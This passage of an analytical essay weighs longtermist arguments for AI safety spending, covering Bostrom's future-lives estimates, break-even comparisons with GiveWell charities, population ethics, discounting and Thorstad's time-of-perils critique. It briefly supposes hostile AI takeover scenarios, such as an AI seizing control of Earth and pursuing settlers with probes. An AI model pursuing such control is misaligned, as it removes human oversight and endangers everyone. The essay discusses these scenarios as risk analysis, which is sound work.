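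Their 38 per cent also gives a rough idea of how much the silence should lower someone's confidence in settlement. Suppose that if settlement is feasible, the sky is silent only if we are alone in the observable universe, and that if it is not feasible, the sky is silent anyway. Someone who initially gave settlement a 50 per cent chance of being feasible should then lower it to

0.5 × 0.38 ÷ (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 28 per cent.

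Someone who started at 20 per cent would end up at about 9 per cent. But someone who started at 50 per cent and was 99 per cent sure that other civilisations exist would fall to about 1 per cent. The silence is strong evidence against settlement only for people who are already confident that intelligent life is common, and that confidence is hard to justify when Earth is the only known example.

*Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy*, a February 2026 preprint, assumes that every habitable Earth-like planet eventually produces intelligent life. It finds that civilisations lasting between roughly 5,000 and 100,000 years could exist in our galaxy without ever detecting one another. That would be a bleak forecast for us, but it depends on that assumption, which the work of Sandberg and colleagues gives us no reason to accept.

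### Aliens who do expand

The silence is also compatible with a universe in which settlement is common. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) try to explain why humans seem to have appeared early. If life must get through n very unlikely steps to reach our level, its chance of doing so grows with the nth power of the time available. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another has a million times the chance. Some small stars will last trillions of years, so most advanced life should appear long after us. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by supposing that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers.

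Their model has three parameters: the number of hard steps, the rate at which expanding civilisations appear, and the speed at which they spread. They estimate that such civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and that we could meet one in 200 million to two billion years. In the model, we do not see them because they spread almost as fast as the light they emit. Ord calculates that a civilisation spreading at half the speed of light would be halfway to us when we first saw it.

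The model assumes that planets of long-lived stars are good places for advanced life, which many astronomers doubt. It also assumes that settling other stars is possible, so it isn't independent evidence for that. If the model is right, humanity's potential future is smaller, because each expanding civilisation eventually gets between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, about 700 to 200,000 times fewer than the 20 billion in Ord's affectable universe. A catastrophe on Earth might also be a smaller loss to the universe than it appears, because aliens could eventually settle many of the galaxies that humanity had failed to reach.

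Hanson's model also implies that discovering the remains of another civilisation in our galaxy would be bad news. If civilisations that stay at home last a million years, we should expect at least one other to have existed in the Milky Way only if fewer than about one in 10,000 go on to expand. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, a June 2026 preprint, questions whether expansion would be visible at all. Machines could spread through a galaxy without capturing most of its starlight, so astronomers might do better to look for small artefacts, for example on the Moon. If that is right, the silence is even weaker evidence about whether settlement is possible.

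Nobody can calculate the probability of settlement with much confidence, but a sceptic can make a rough estimate. They might give self-replicating probes a 20 per cent chance of being feasible, then lower it to 9 per cent because we see no sign of other civilisations. If they also think a surviving civilisation is as likely as not to use the probes to fill at least the Milky Way with minds, the result is about 4 per cent. That is far higher than the mugger's 10^-16, and higher than the 1 per cent Bostrom allowed for his larger estimate, although his figure also has to cover the other conditions for a future that large. But there is much less evidence for this probability than for that of smarter-than-human AI, since no existing machine can copy itself from rock, let alone after crossing interstellar space. The lack of support for the probability is therefore a more serious objection here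 than its size.

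## How many lives are at stake if some assumptions are false

If nobody ever settles another star, the number of possible future lives falls from 10^52, Bostrom's larger estimate, to 10^16, all on Earth. Other assumptions behind the estimate could also be false. We can see how much each one matters by working out how many lives would still be possible without it, and what chance of making a difference an action would then need to be worth taking.

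An action's break-even probability is the difference-making probability at which it does as much expected good as the best ordinary use of the same money. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, puts the cost of saving a life through its four recommended programmes at between $3,500 and $5,500. At $5,000 a life, a billion dollars saves 200,000 people. If a catastrophe would cost N lives, spending the billion on prevention breaks even when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 200,000 ÷ N.

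| Future | Lives at stake | What it assumes | Break-even probability for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 × 10^9 | The catastrophe kills everyone | 2.5 × 10^-5 |
| Earth for a billion years | 10^16 | Humanity lasts that long, and future lives are good and count | 2 × 10^-11 |
| Biological people across the reachable universe | 10^32 | As for Earth, and people can settle other stars | 2 × 10^-27 |
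| Digital minds across the reachable universe | 10^52 | As for biological people, and computers can run conscious minds | 2 × 10^-47 |

The top figure is one chance in 40,000, and the bottom one is about the chance of picking a particular molecule at random from all the water in the oceans.

In practice, a billion dollars may save fewer people than the table assumes. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that the foundation, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has committed more than $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations and believes it has saved over 100,000 lives. That rate would halve every figure in the last column, but the change matters only in the first row.

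### Where the numbers come from

Bostrom follows the philosopher Derek Parfit in supposing that Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. He adds that at least a billion people could live on it at a time. If each lives for a century, that makes 10^9 × 10^9 ÷ 100, or 10^16 lives. A billion people is only an eighth of today's population, but assuming a billion years is generous, because humanity would have to survive that whole time.

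Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, more cautiously assumes that humanity will last about a million years, a typical span for a mammal species. At 11 billion lives a century, that comes to about 10^14 lives. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper on the long-term future reaches the same figure by assuming a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts a billion years, with ten billion lives a century. With 10^14 lives at stake, the break-even probability is 2 × 10^-9.

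For biological people across the reachable universe, Bostrom counts the galaxies that lie within about 15 billion light years. At the density he assumes, they contain 6 × 10^51 kilograms of ordinary matter, and his allowance for matter that doesn't shine leaves roughly 3 × 10^19 stars like the Sun. He supposes that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people can live for a billion years:

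3 × 10^19 × 10^-3 × 10^9 × 10^9 = 3 × 10^34 life-years.

Bostrom estimates 10^34 years of life, which is 10^32 lives of a century each. He admits several inputs are debatable but says an error of a few orders of magnitude would hardly affect the conclusion.

The estimate for digital minds goes back to Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". It relies on a calculation by the futurist Robert Bradbury, who thought that computers built with advanced nanotechnology could use one star's energy to perform 10^42 operations a second. If a human brain performs 10^17, each star could run 10^25 minds at once. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10^13 stars and could therefore run 10^38 minds. If each mind lives for a century, 10^38 possible lifetimes are lost for every century that nobody uses those stars.

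Bostrom concluded, as Ord does, that safety matters far more than speed. If the stars last five billion years, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of ever using them is worth a delay of about 50 million years.

To reach 10^52, Bostrom applied the same method to the whole reachable universe:

3 × 10^19 stars × 10^25 minds × 5 × 10^9 years = 1.5 × 10^54 life-years.

He says this is equivalent to 10^71 operations, but the figure should be over 10^78 because he left out the roughly 30 million seconds in a year. The error doesn't affect the number of lives, which is calculated from the numbers of stars and minds.

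*How big is the cosmic endowment?* (2014), a passage from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, raised the estimate to at least 10^58 lives, mainly by assuming more efficient computers. Newberry instead estimated digital lives from the energy they would need. He supposes that each digital mind needs about 20 watts, as a brain does, and that together they use 1 per cent of a star's output. That gives 10^23 minds per star, a hundred times fewer than Bostrom's 10^25. But Newberry assumes more stars and about a trillion years, so he gets 10^54 lives. The rough agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because both calculations assume that computers can be conscious and that someone will fill the universe with them.

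Newberry also gives separate estimates for futures that extend less far.

| How far people spread | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^45 |
| Affectable universe | 10^45 | 10^54 |

His estimates of the number of biological lives in space are far higher than Bostrom's because he assumes that people will build habitats that use nearly all of a star's light, instead of waiting for suitable planets.

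### Doubting space and doubting AI

People could still settle the Solar System if they never reached other stars. The Sun gives off about two billion times the energy that reaches Earth, so Newberry estimates that the Solar System could hold 10^27 biological lives. He imagines a very sceptical reader who gives settlement of the Solar System a 1 in 10,000 chance, rules out going any further, and expects digital minds to receive a trillionth of humanity's resources. Newberry, who calls his report a working draft that probably contains errors, says this reader should expect 10^28 lives. But his own inputs give 10^27 × 10^-4, or 10^23, and the digital minds add only a thousandth to that. The corrected number is still ten million times Bostrom's estimate for Earth.

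Suppose instead that nobody can live anywhere but Earth. The case for preventing an AI catastrophe then depends on how much the money reduces the risk. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) offer what they consider a highly conservative guess, that the chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century is at least 0.1 per cent and that a billion well-spent dollars would reduce that chance by at least 1 per cent of its value. Multiplying the two lower bounds gives a 10^-5 chance that the money prevents a catastrophe. They concede that no hard quantitative evidence supports such estimates. If the guess is right and 10^16 lives are at stake, the billion dollars saves 10^11 expected lives, 500,000 times as many as GiveWell's charities would save with the same money. If 10^14 lives are at stake, it still saves 5,000 times as many. On these figures, the case for preventing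 an AI catastrophe holds even if interstellar travel is impossible.

If smarter-than-human AI is impossible, it can't kill anyone or seize power, so money spent on controlling it prevents nothing, whether we count 10^52 lives or only the 8 billion people alive now. Proof that such AI is impossible would therefore defeat this use of the argument completely, while proof that starships are impossible would only reduce the stakes.

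The difference also affects how to combine the probabilities. Safety work matters only if smarter-than-human AI is possible, so its stakes depend on the probability of settlement if such AI is possible. That should be higher than the overall probability, because the AI would help to design and run the probes. Suppose someone gives AI a 50 per cent chance of being possible, and gives settlement a 20 per cent chance with AI's help but 1 per cent without it. Their overall probability of settlement is 10.5 per cent, but they should use 20 per cent when they calculate the stakes of AI safety. Multiplying the probability that AI is possible by the overall probability of settlement, as though the two were independent, gives an answer that is too low.

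### If computers cannot be conscious

Without conscious digital minds, Bostrom's estimate falls from 10^52 lives to 10^32. The forum entry *Astronomical waste*, which summarises his 2003 paper, states the assumption that consciousness depends on the brain's functional organisation, a view philosophers call functionalism. In its simplest form, a state counts as pain because of what causes it and what it causes, so anything with the same pattern of causes and effects would be in pain, whatever it is made of.

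The philosopher David Chalmers supports the idea with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. Because the signals stay the same, so does the person's behaviour, including what they say about how vivid colours look. If the finished chip brain has no experiences, the person's experiences either vanished all at once when the surgeons replaced a single neuron, or faded while the person sincerely insisted nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe and concludes that the chip brain would be conscious.

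Searle rejected arguments for conscious programs and pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet. Under integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, running the right program isn't enough for consciousness either. Consciousness depends on physical causes and effects inside the hardware, so an ordinary computer would have hardly any, even while it simulated a whole brain perfectly. A civilisation that accepted the theory could still build machines wired more like brains. Greaves and MacAskill say that the leading theories in philosophy of mind support digital consciousness. Functionalism is indeed popular, but nobody has a test that would settle the question, and observing behaviour can't settle it when both sides expect the same behaviour.

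The loss from an AI catastrophe also depends on whether AIs can be conscious. In the takeover that Greaves and MacAskill describe, the AI settles the stars itself, with a vast workforce of other AIs. If those AIs are conscious, the loss is the difference between the value of their lives and the value of the lives that humanity would have created. If their lives were 90 per cent as good, the loss would be worth 10^51 lives instead of 10^52. If they were miserable, it would be more than 10^52. If computers can't be conscious, the AIs would leave behind a future that Bostrom calls "uninhabited", but the digital minds we might have created would have been worth nothing either, so the loss would be the 10^32 biological lives.

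It is also doubtful whether lives are the right unit for counting digital beings. One reader of Bostrom's 2014 passage objects that such beings might be almost immortal, able to copy themselves, or organised in swarms without clear individuals. It is not obvious how many human lives a swarm is worth, or whether a thousand identical copies of one happy life are worth a thousand times as much as one.

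### If future people are not an additional good

Bostrom assumes that creating a happy person does as much good as adding the same number of happy years to an existing person's life. This is the total view in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Many people reject it. On a person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist are not badly off, so human extinction harms only those who are alive when it happens. If it happened soon, the stakes would be 8 × 10^9 lives, however many people could have lived afterwards.

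Greaves and MacAskill accept that this weakens the case for preventing extinction, but they argue that AI could cause another kind of catastrophe. Suppose a dictator uses smarter-than-human AI to make his rule permanent. Billions of people will live in the future whatever we do, and safety work might make their lives better. Someone can think that work is worthwhile without thinking it is good to create extra people.

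A strict person-affecting view rejects even that. Almost anything we do changes who meets whom and which children they conceive, so the people who would live under the dictator are not the people who would have lived in freedom, and neither group is worse off than it would otherwise have been. The same reasoning gives us no reason to leave a tolerable climate to people born three centuries from now, which most philosophers take as a sign that the view is too strict. Looser versions compare the two populations person by person, even though the individuals differ, and so count the dictatorship as a disaster. They still give little weight to the people who would never be born if the AI killed everyone.

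Future lives also count for less if we discount them for being in the future. At 1 per cent a year, a life lived 10,000 years from now counts for less than 10^-43 of a life today. A million years from now, when slow probes would have crossed the Milky Way, a life's discounted value would have more than 4,000 zeros after the decimal point, and 10^52 lives would be worth practically nothing. Because the discount compounds every year, it can offset numbers so large that other objections seem to make little difference. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that even a modest rate would defeat their argument. They reply that almost all moral philosophers reject discounting people's welfare merely because it comes later. Economists are more divided. In a survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38 per cent of economists who specialise in the subject favoured a zero rate.

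### If future lives are not worth living

All the calculations so far assume that the average future life is good. If it were bad, preventing extinction would do harm, and a larger future would mean more harm.

Suppose the average future life will be either good or equally bad. Someone who is 90 per cent confident that it will be good should multiply the stakes by 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. At 60 per cent the multiplier is 0.2, a reduction that barely matters when the stakes are 10^52. But at 40 per cent it is −0.2, and the same rule that implied we should protect humanity now implies we should welcome its end. A larger exponent then only strengthens that conclusion, which looks wrong. The other doubts considered here can make the stakes smaller but not negative.

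There is some evidence that present human lives are good. Gregory Lewis, a writer on catastrophic risk, cites the World Values Survey when discussing his own estimates. In its 2014 wave, Egypt was the only country where fewer than half of respondents called themselves happy. But this is little evidence about the lives of digital minds in a billion years. Bostrom argues that we should keep humanity going because wiser successors could find out what is worth having and steer towards it, though they could do this only if they stay in control of their future. The case for preventing a permanent dictatorship is again easier to make, because when a civilisation will exist either way, making it less bad is an improvement even if it never becomes good.

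### Robust or Pascalian?

Anyone who is 99 per cent sure that an assumption is false still multiplies the stakes by a hundredth. Suppose someone is that doubtful about interstellar settlement, about digital consciousness and about whether future lives count at all. The three doubts together turn 10^52 lives into 10^46, and the break-even probability for a billion dollars is 2 × 10^-41. (Treating doubt about a moral theory like doubt about a rocket is itself controversial.)

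Defenders see this as a strength. *Strong longtermism is simply correct*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that debating the size of the future is pointless, since a credence of only 1 in 10^16 that there will be 10^56 people gives 10^40 expected people. But Pascal assigned the same probability to the mugger keeping his promise. If the conclusion holds at that probability, it doesn't depend on the evidence for space settlement or conscious computers.

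Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that the largest future given any probability usually determines the expected number of lives. For example, a 0.01 per cent chance of settling the Milky Way contributes 10^32 lives by itself. They sympathise with the worry that this would make their case depend on tiny credences in speculative scenarios. So they also test their case with 10^18 and 10^14 expected lives, which answers the worry better than insisting on the largest estimate would.

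Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that humanity will never leave Earth, gives a 1 per cent chance to a future of 10^52 lives, and must choose between two projects. The first is certain to save humanity if it stays on Earth but does nothing otherwise. Its expected value is about 10^16 lives. The second helps only if humanity would settle the stars, and even then it has only a 10^-33 chance of saving that future. Its expected value is 0.01 × 10^-33 × 10^52, or 10^17 lives, so by this measure the person should choose it. That choice is Pascalian because it lets a 10^-33 chance beat a sure rescue in the case the person thinks almost certain, not because of the 1 per cent doubt, which is ordinary.

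This objection has no force against someone whose case also works with the smaller futures.

### Counting only people alive now

To see how small the stakes can get, Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, counts only people who are already alive. At the time there were 7.6 billion, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If they all died at once, they would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion life-years. Lewis assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century, spread evenly over the years, and that spending a billion dollars a year would reduce this risk by a hundredth. The risk in a given year then falls by about one in a million, and in his model a billion dollars saves 330,000 expected life-years.

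Dividing one by the other gives about $3,000 per life-year. Lewis reports a higher average, $9,200, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000, presumably because he averaged the cost over many simulated cases, including some in which the money achieves little. Both figures are well below $100,000 per life-year, which people in rich countries often consider a reasonable price for health care. But they are much higher than the cost for GiveWell's charities. If $5,000 saves a child who lives another 60 years, a life-year costs about $83.

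Lewis's risk estimate was not specific to AI. A commenter on his post supposed that AI has a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone within 50 years and that an extra billion dollars for safety research would remove a hundredth of that risk. That would save 8 million lives in expectation at $125 each, far less than GiveWell's figure of $5,000. The commenter and Lewis agree about whose lives to count, but the commenter assumes that a billion dollars reduces the risk by about a thousand times as much as Lewis assumes. Lewis observes that such disagreements are mostly about the facts and have little to do with population ethics.

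The 10^-5 that Greaves and MacAskill suggest falls between the two. If only present people are at stake, a billion dollars would then save 80,000 expected lives, fewer than half as many as it would save through GiveWell's charities. The gap is wider in years of life, because those charities mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. So a donor who cares only about people alive today and accepts that guess should give to malaria prevention.

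A government, by contrast, usually asks whether a safety measure is worth what its own citizens would pay, and doesn't have to show that the money would do less good elsewhere in the world. American agencies value preventing one expected death at more than $10 million. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans come to $3.4 × 10^15, so lowering the risk of extinction by 10^-5 is worth $34 billion to the United States, even without counting foreigners or future generations. Spending a billion dollars would break even if it lowered the risk by 3 × 10^-7, and Lewis's one in a million would repay it three times over.

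### Which conclusions need the larger numbers

The case for heavy public spending on preventing extinction therefore doesn't depend on astronomical stakes, provided that the money reduces the risk by roughly these amounts. Putting that work ahead of the best charities usually requires more lives to be at stake, though how many more depends on the danger. Greaves and MacAskill estimate how much spending could reduce the risks from asteroids, pandemics and AI. The last column below gives the number of lives that would have to be at stake for a billion dollars spent on each risk to do as much good as the same amount given to GiveWell's charities.

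| Work | Reduction in risk per $1 billion | Lives needed to match GiveWell |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 3 × 10^-12 | 7 × 10^16 |
| Strengthening health care against pandemics | 2 × 10^-9 | 10^14 |
| AI safety and policy | 10^-5 | 2 × 10^10 |

Asteroid detection beats malaria prevention only if the future holds more lives than the 10^16 Bostrom estimates for Earth. Reducing risk from AI beats it if the future holds about 20 billion lives, roughly the number of people alive now plus those who will be born over the next century. Someone can therefore put AI ahead of malaria without assuming that people will settle space. But the estimate of how much asteroid detection reduces risk comes from decades of astronomy, while the estimate for AI is a guess. If the AI estimate is a thousand times too high, the future has to contain 2 × 10^13 lives for AI to come out ahead.

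Only far larger numbers would support the claim that reducing existential risk should come before every other cause, almost regardless of how little each dollar achieves. Another cause can take priority by being three times as effective if 20 billion lives are at stake, but if the number is 10^52, only causes that also affect the distant future can.

The case for a long delay in developing smarter-than-human AI also depends on counting future lives. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. Suppose, optimistically, that safe smarter-than-human AI would quickly prevent most of those deaths. If only people alive now count, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by at least about 0.75 percentage points. If 10^16 future lives count as well, lowering the probability by 6 × 10^-9 is enough. Someone who expects a year of extra safety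 research to cut the risk from 10 per cent to 9 per cent should favour waiting on either view, but only counting future lives could justify waiting a thousand years for the same reduction.

Bostrom points out that advanced technology might let people live for as long as they had the resources, so even someone who counts only present people could have astronomical stakes. If each of us could live for a million years, extinction would destroy 8 × 10^15 life-years. But anyone who died during a delay would also lose their million years. The losses from extinction and from delay grow in the same proportion, so a year's delay still has to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to be justified.

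## Would safety gained now last?

Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives on Earth assumes that humanity survives for a billion years. If humanity avoids an AI catastrophe this century but dies in a pandemic in the next, preventing the catastrophe gained it about a hundred years. A vast future can therefore be physically possible but have a modest expected value, if humanity faces enough risks of extinction along the way.

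### What one safer century is worth

David Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts that AI progress will keep accelerating, works this out in *High risk, low reward* (2023), using a simple model that he credits to Ord. It assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value v, and that every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

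v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk stays at 20 per cent per century, which is close to several published estimates for this century, the expected value of the whole future is equal to that of only four centuries, compared with 999 centuries at a risk of 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks as they were. The probability that they prevent a catastrophe is f × r. If humanity survives this century, it has this century's v plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The gain is therefore

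fr × v/r = fv.

The level of risk cancels out, so halving it from 20 to 10 per cent is worth as much as halving it from 2 to 1 per cent. In a more dangerous world, halving the risk is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but the future it saves is expected to be shorter. Since f, the fraction of this century's risk removed, cannot exceed 1, even eliminating that risk entirely is worth only one extra century.

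With 10^10 lives per century, cutting the risk by a hundredth (f = 0.01) gains 10^8 lives. If the risk is 20 per cent, the same cut lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, and multiplying that by 10^16 lives would give 2 × 10^13, which is 200,000 times as many. But a humanity that runs a 20 per cent risk every century can expect only 5 × 10^10 lives if it survives this one.

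Greaves and MacAskill guess that a billion dollars lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by 10^-5. With the 5 × 10^10 lives at stake in Thorstad's bleak model, that would save 500,000 lives in expectation, two and a half times as many as GiveWell's charities would save with the same money. AI safety therefore stays ahead of malaria prevention even in that model, though it would fall behind if the guess were three times too high. Pandemic work needs 10^14 lives at stake to come out ahead, which would require the risk in every century to be 0.01 per cent or less.

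Thorstad also lets later centuries be more valuable than ours. The table gives his results for the value of cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent, measured in centuries like the present one.

| How the value of a century grows | Constant risk of 20% | Constant risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 50 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 49,950 |
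| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 75 million |

If settlers spread through space in all directions at a steady speed, the volume they occupied would grow with the cube of time. This growth makes the stakes enormous when the risk is low, but at a risk of 20 per cent a century, humanity is unlikely to last long enough to benefit much. At that rate, the chance of surviving the million years that slow probes would take to cross the Milky Way would be about 10^-969.

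These formulas leave out the possibility of a sudden jump in value. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues that a space civilisation bound to destroy itself within 10,000 years might still create immense value first, perhaps as digital minds. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that the Solar System could support 10^19 lives a century. If humanity needed five centuries to reach that level and ran a 20 per cent risk every century, it would have a one in three chance of getting there, and the expected number of lives afterwards would still be more than 10^19. A permanently high risk rules out settling the galaxy, but the stakes are not modest if any century in the near future is vastly more populous than ours.

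### Three corrections to published estimates

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad recalculates several well-known estimates of the value of preventing extinction. In his view, the three mistakes are focusing on cumulative risk, ignoring background risk and neglecting population dynamics.

Cumulative risk is the chance that a catastrophe happens at least once over a long period. When Bostrom multiplied 10^16 lives by a reduction in risk of 10^-8, he was treating the reduction as a 10^-8 chance of saving all ten million centuries. Thorstad points out that for humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting so long, the risk per century must be below about two in a million, since

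(1 − 1.8 × 10^-6)^10,000,000 ≈ 10^-8.

That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the risk many people think we face now. Thorstad concludes that Bostrom has made an enormous change look tiny, and that nobody alive can make that change because we have little control over risks in distant centuries.

Defenders of Bostrom answer that the safety project only has to get humanity past the present danger. It doesn't have to lower later risks itself, because they may fall for other reasons. The defenders add that risks that low do occur in nature, since the nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years. This is a good reply to the charge that Bostrom's project is much larger than it appears. But it introduces a probability that he left out, the chance that later risks will fall that far. Some defenders say that a chance of one in a million would be enough for his purposes, though it would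 reduce his figure of a hundred million lives to a hundred.

The background risk is the risk that something else destroys humanity. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated what spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by a hundredth would achieve. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for another million years, which puts 10^16 years of life at stake. In one of their three models, the chance of a biological extinction is between 5 × 10^-5 and 1.4 × 10^-4 per century, so saving a year of life costs between $18 and $50. Thorstad adds other causes of extinction to the calculation.

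| Calculation | Cost per life-year if total risk is 20% a century | If total risk is 1% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie's original | $18 to $50 | $18 to $50 |
| With background risk, and a cut in biological risk in every century | $7,100 to $20,000 | $18 to $50 |
| With background risk, and a cut in this century only | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

Governments often pay tens of thousands of dollars to save a year of life, so most of these figures would still justify public spending. But none in the bottom row comes near the $100 or so that GiveWell's charities need to do the same. Thorstad's correction is right for someone who thinks the total risk will stay at 20 per cent for ever. Someone who is unsure has to average over the possibilities, and long futures raise that average a lot. A 1 in 400 chance that humanity lasts as long as the nautilus family adds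 1.25 million years to its expected lifespan, more than Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed in total.

Finally, Thorstad says that people who estimate future population confuse how many people a place could hold with how many will live there. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children each, down from more than five in 1965, and in South Korea the figure is 1.1. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the worldwide rate settled at 1.66, the population would shrink towards nothing and no more than 20 to 30 billion people would ever be born. MacAskill's estimate for Earth is 5 × 10^16, about two million times as many.

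If Geruso and Spears are right, AI safety and malaria prevention do about equally well, because their figure of 20 billion lives is also what Greaves and MacAskill's guess implies AI work needs to match GiveWell. But extending a birth rate over thousands of years is much more speculative than extending it to 2100. Bentham's Bulldog replies that even a 1 per cent chance of people filling the available space would leave the stakes enormous. Thorstad himself notes that birth rates wouldn't limit digital minds programmed to value expansion. He adds that someone who cares about large populations might then have to put the safety of digital minds ahead of that of human beings, and leaves readers to decide what to make of that.

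### How low later risk must fall

In all these calculations, a high risk reduces the value of safety gained now because the risk persists. The time of perils hypothesis holds instead that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. The idea goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that many civilisations discover how to destroy themselves and that some learn restraint in time.

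Let N be the number of dangerous centuries, counting this one, and let s be the risk per century after they end. A safe future is then worth v(1 − s)/s. Cutting this century's risk by f prevents a catastrophe with probability fr, as before, but humanity must also get through the other N − 1 dangerous centuries to reach safety. Most of the gain is therefore

fr × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s)/s,

and the dangerous centuries themselves add less than fv. The table shows what a 10 per cent cut is worth, again in centuries, if the risk is 20 per cent until the danger passes.

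| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

*High risk, low reward* explains the last column with a comparison. Someone who faces a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend, but can expect a long life if they survive it, should do a great deal to survive Saturday. If they faced the same chance every day for a year, they would have almost no hope of surviving the year and would do better to enjoy the time left.

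Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 lives requires the risk in later centuries to be only about one in a million per century, because at 10^10 lives a century, humanity would have to last another million centuries on average. Ord puts the risk from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes alone a hundred times higher, at one in 10,000 per century. If people eliminated every danger of their own making and the natural risk stayed the same, the expected number of future lives would be about 10^14, which is still plenty to justify work on AI safety.

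The hypothesis can dominate the calculation even if nobody is confident in it. A commenter on *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad's series of blog posts based on the paper, imagined ten centuries with a 10 per cent risk in each, followed by a risk of one in a million per century. Suppose that a billion people live in each century and that someone cuts this century's risk by one part in a hundred million. If the risk never fell, that would be worth ten lives. On the commenter's assumptions, it is worth about 390,000. (The comment gives 1.4 million, which is too high.) The commenter gives these assumptions only a 5 per cent chance, but that still leaves an expected 19,000 or so lives.

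Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, calls the hypothesis "probably false". He may be right, but to conclude that the stakes are modest he needs to be almost certain that risk will never fall very far. Suppose that risk either stays at 20 per cent per century for ever, or stays there for two centuries and then falls to one in a million per century. The second possibility would contribute as many expected lives as the first even if its probability were only about six in a million. Nobody can forecast the distant future confidently enough to rule out a chance that small. But the 5 per cent figure is no better supported. It is not small enough to make the reasoning Pascalian, though its lack of support may well do so.

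### Would spreading out make us safe?

Those who believe in a time of perils have to explain why risk would fall. They think it is high today because technology has become so powerful, but technology will presumably become more powerful still. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague, and notes that even large improvements would not be enough. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's people began to care equally about everyone, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that richer societies will spend more on safety and less on extra consumption, much as rich countries clean up their rivers. But his model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas the risks that worry people most come from new technology. It also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on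 safety, which they plainly don't.

A more popular reason is that no single disaster could destroy many settlements scattered through space. If ten settlements each had an independent 20 per cent chance of perishing in a given century, the chance of all ten perishing in that century would be about one in ten million, and survivors could resettle the empty places. Spreading out protects very well against asteroids and volcanoes. But it would achieve little at first, because natural causes are a tiny part of the total risk this century, which Ord puts at one in six.

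Most of the rest comes from engineered diseases and AI, where disasters on different planets aren't independent. A ship can carry a pathogen to Mars. *High risk, low reward* questions whether a machine that had taken control of all life on Earth would be defeated by "a few stubborn Martian colonists". A hostile AI could also follow settlers to other stars in similar probes, possibly faster ones. Settlers travelling 40 light years at a tenth of the speed of light would take 400 years to arrive, while an AI that launched probes at half the speed of light would need only 80.

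The settlers would also take the danger with them, because they would need advanced AI to build anything. Suppose that each of 100 settlements has a 1 per cent chance per century of losing control of its AI. The chance that at least one does so in a given century is 63 per cent. Spreading out makes humanity much safer if the other settlements can defend themselves, but less safe if a hostile AI in one place can conquer all the rest. Nobody knows whether attack or defence has the advantage between stars. Distance would help the defenders, since a warning sent at the speed of light could arrive years before the attacker's probes. Thorstad objects that humanity won't be spread widely enough to benefit for many millennia, by which time a 20 per cent risk per century would almost certainly have destroyed it. Settlers could reach the nearest stars within a few centuries with help from smarter-than-human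 AI, but the danger from that AI would appear on Earth first.

### Would advanced AI make us safe?

The other usual reason for expecting safety is AI itself. A smarter-than-human AI that shared our goals could watch for new diseases, deflect asteroids, and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. Bostrom has suggested that a single authority with such powers could end the time of perils. *High risk, low reward* sets this argument aside in a footnote, on the grounds that it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large omission when the risk at issue is AI, because the argument applies most directly to that risk.

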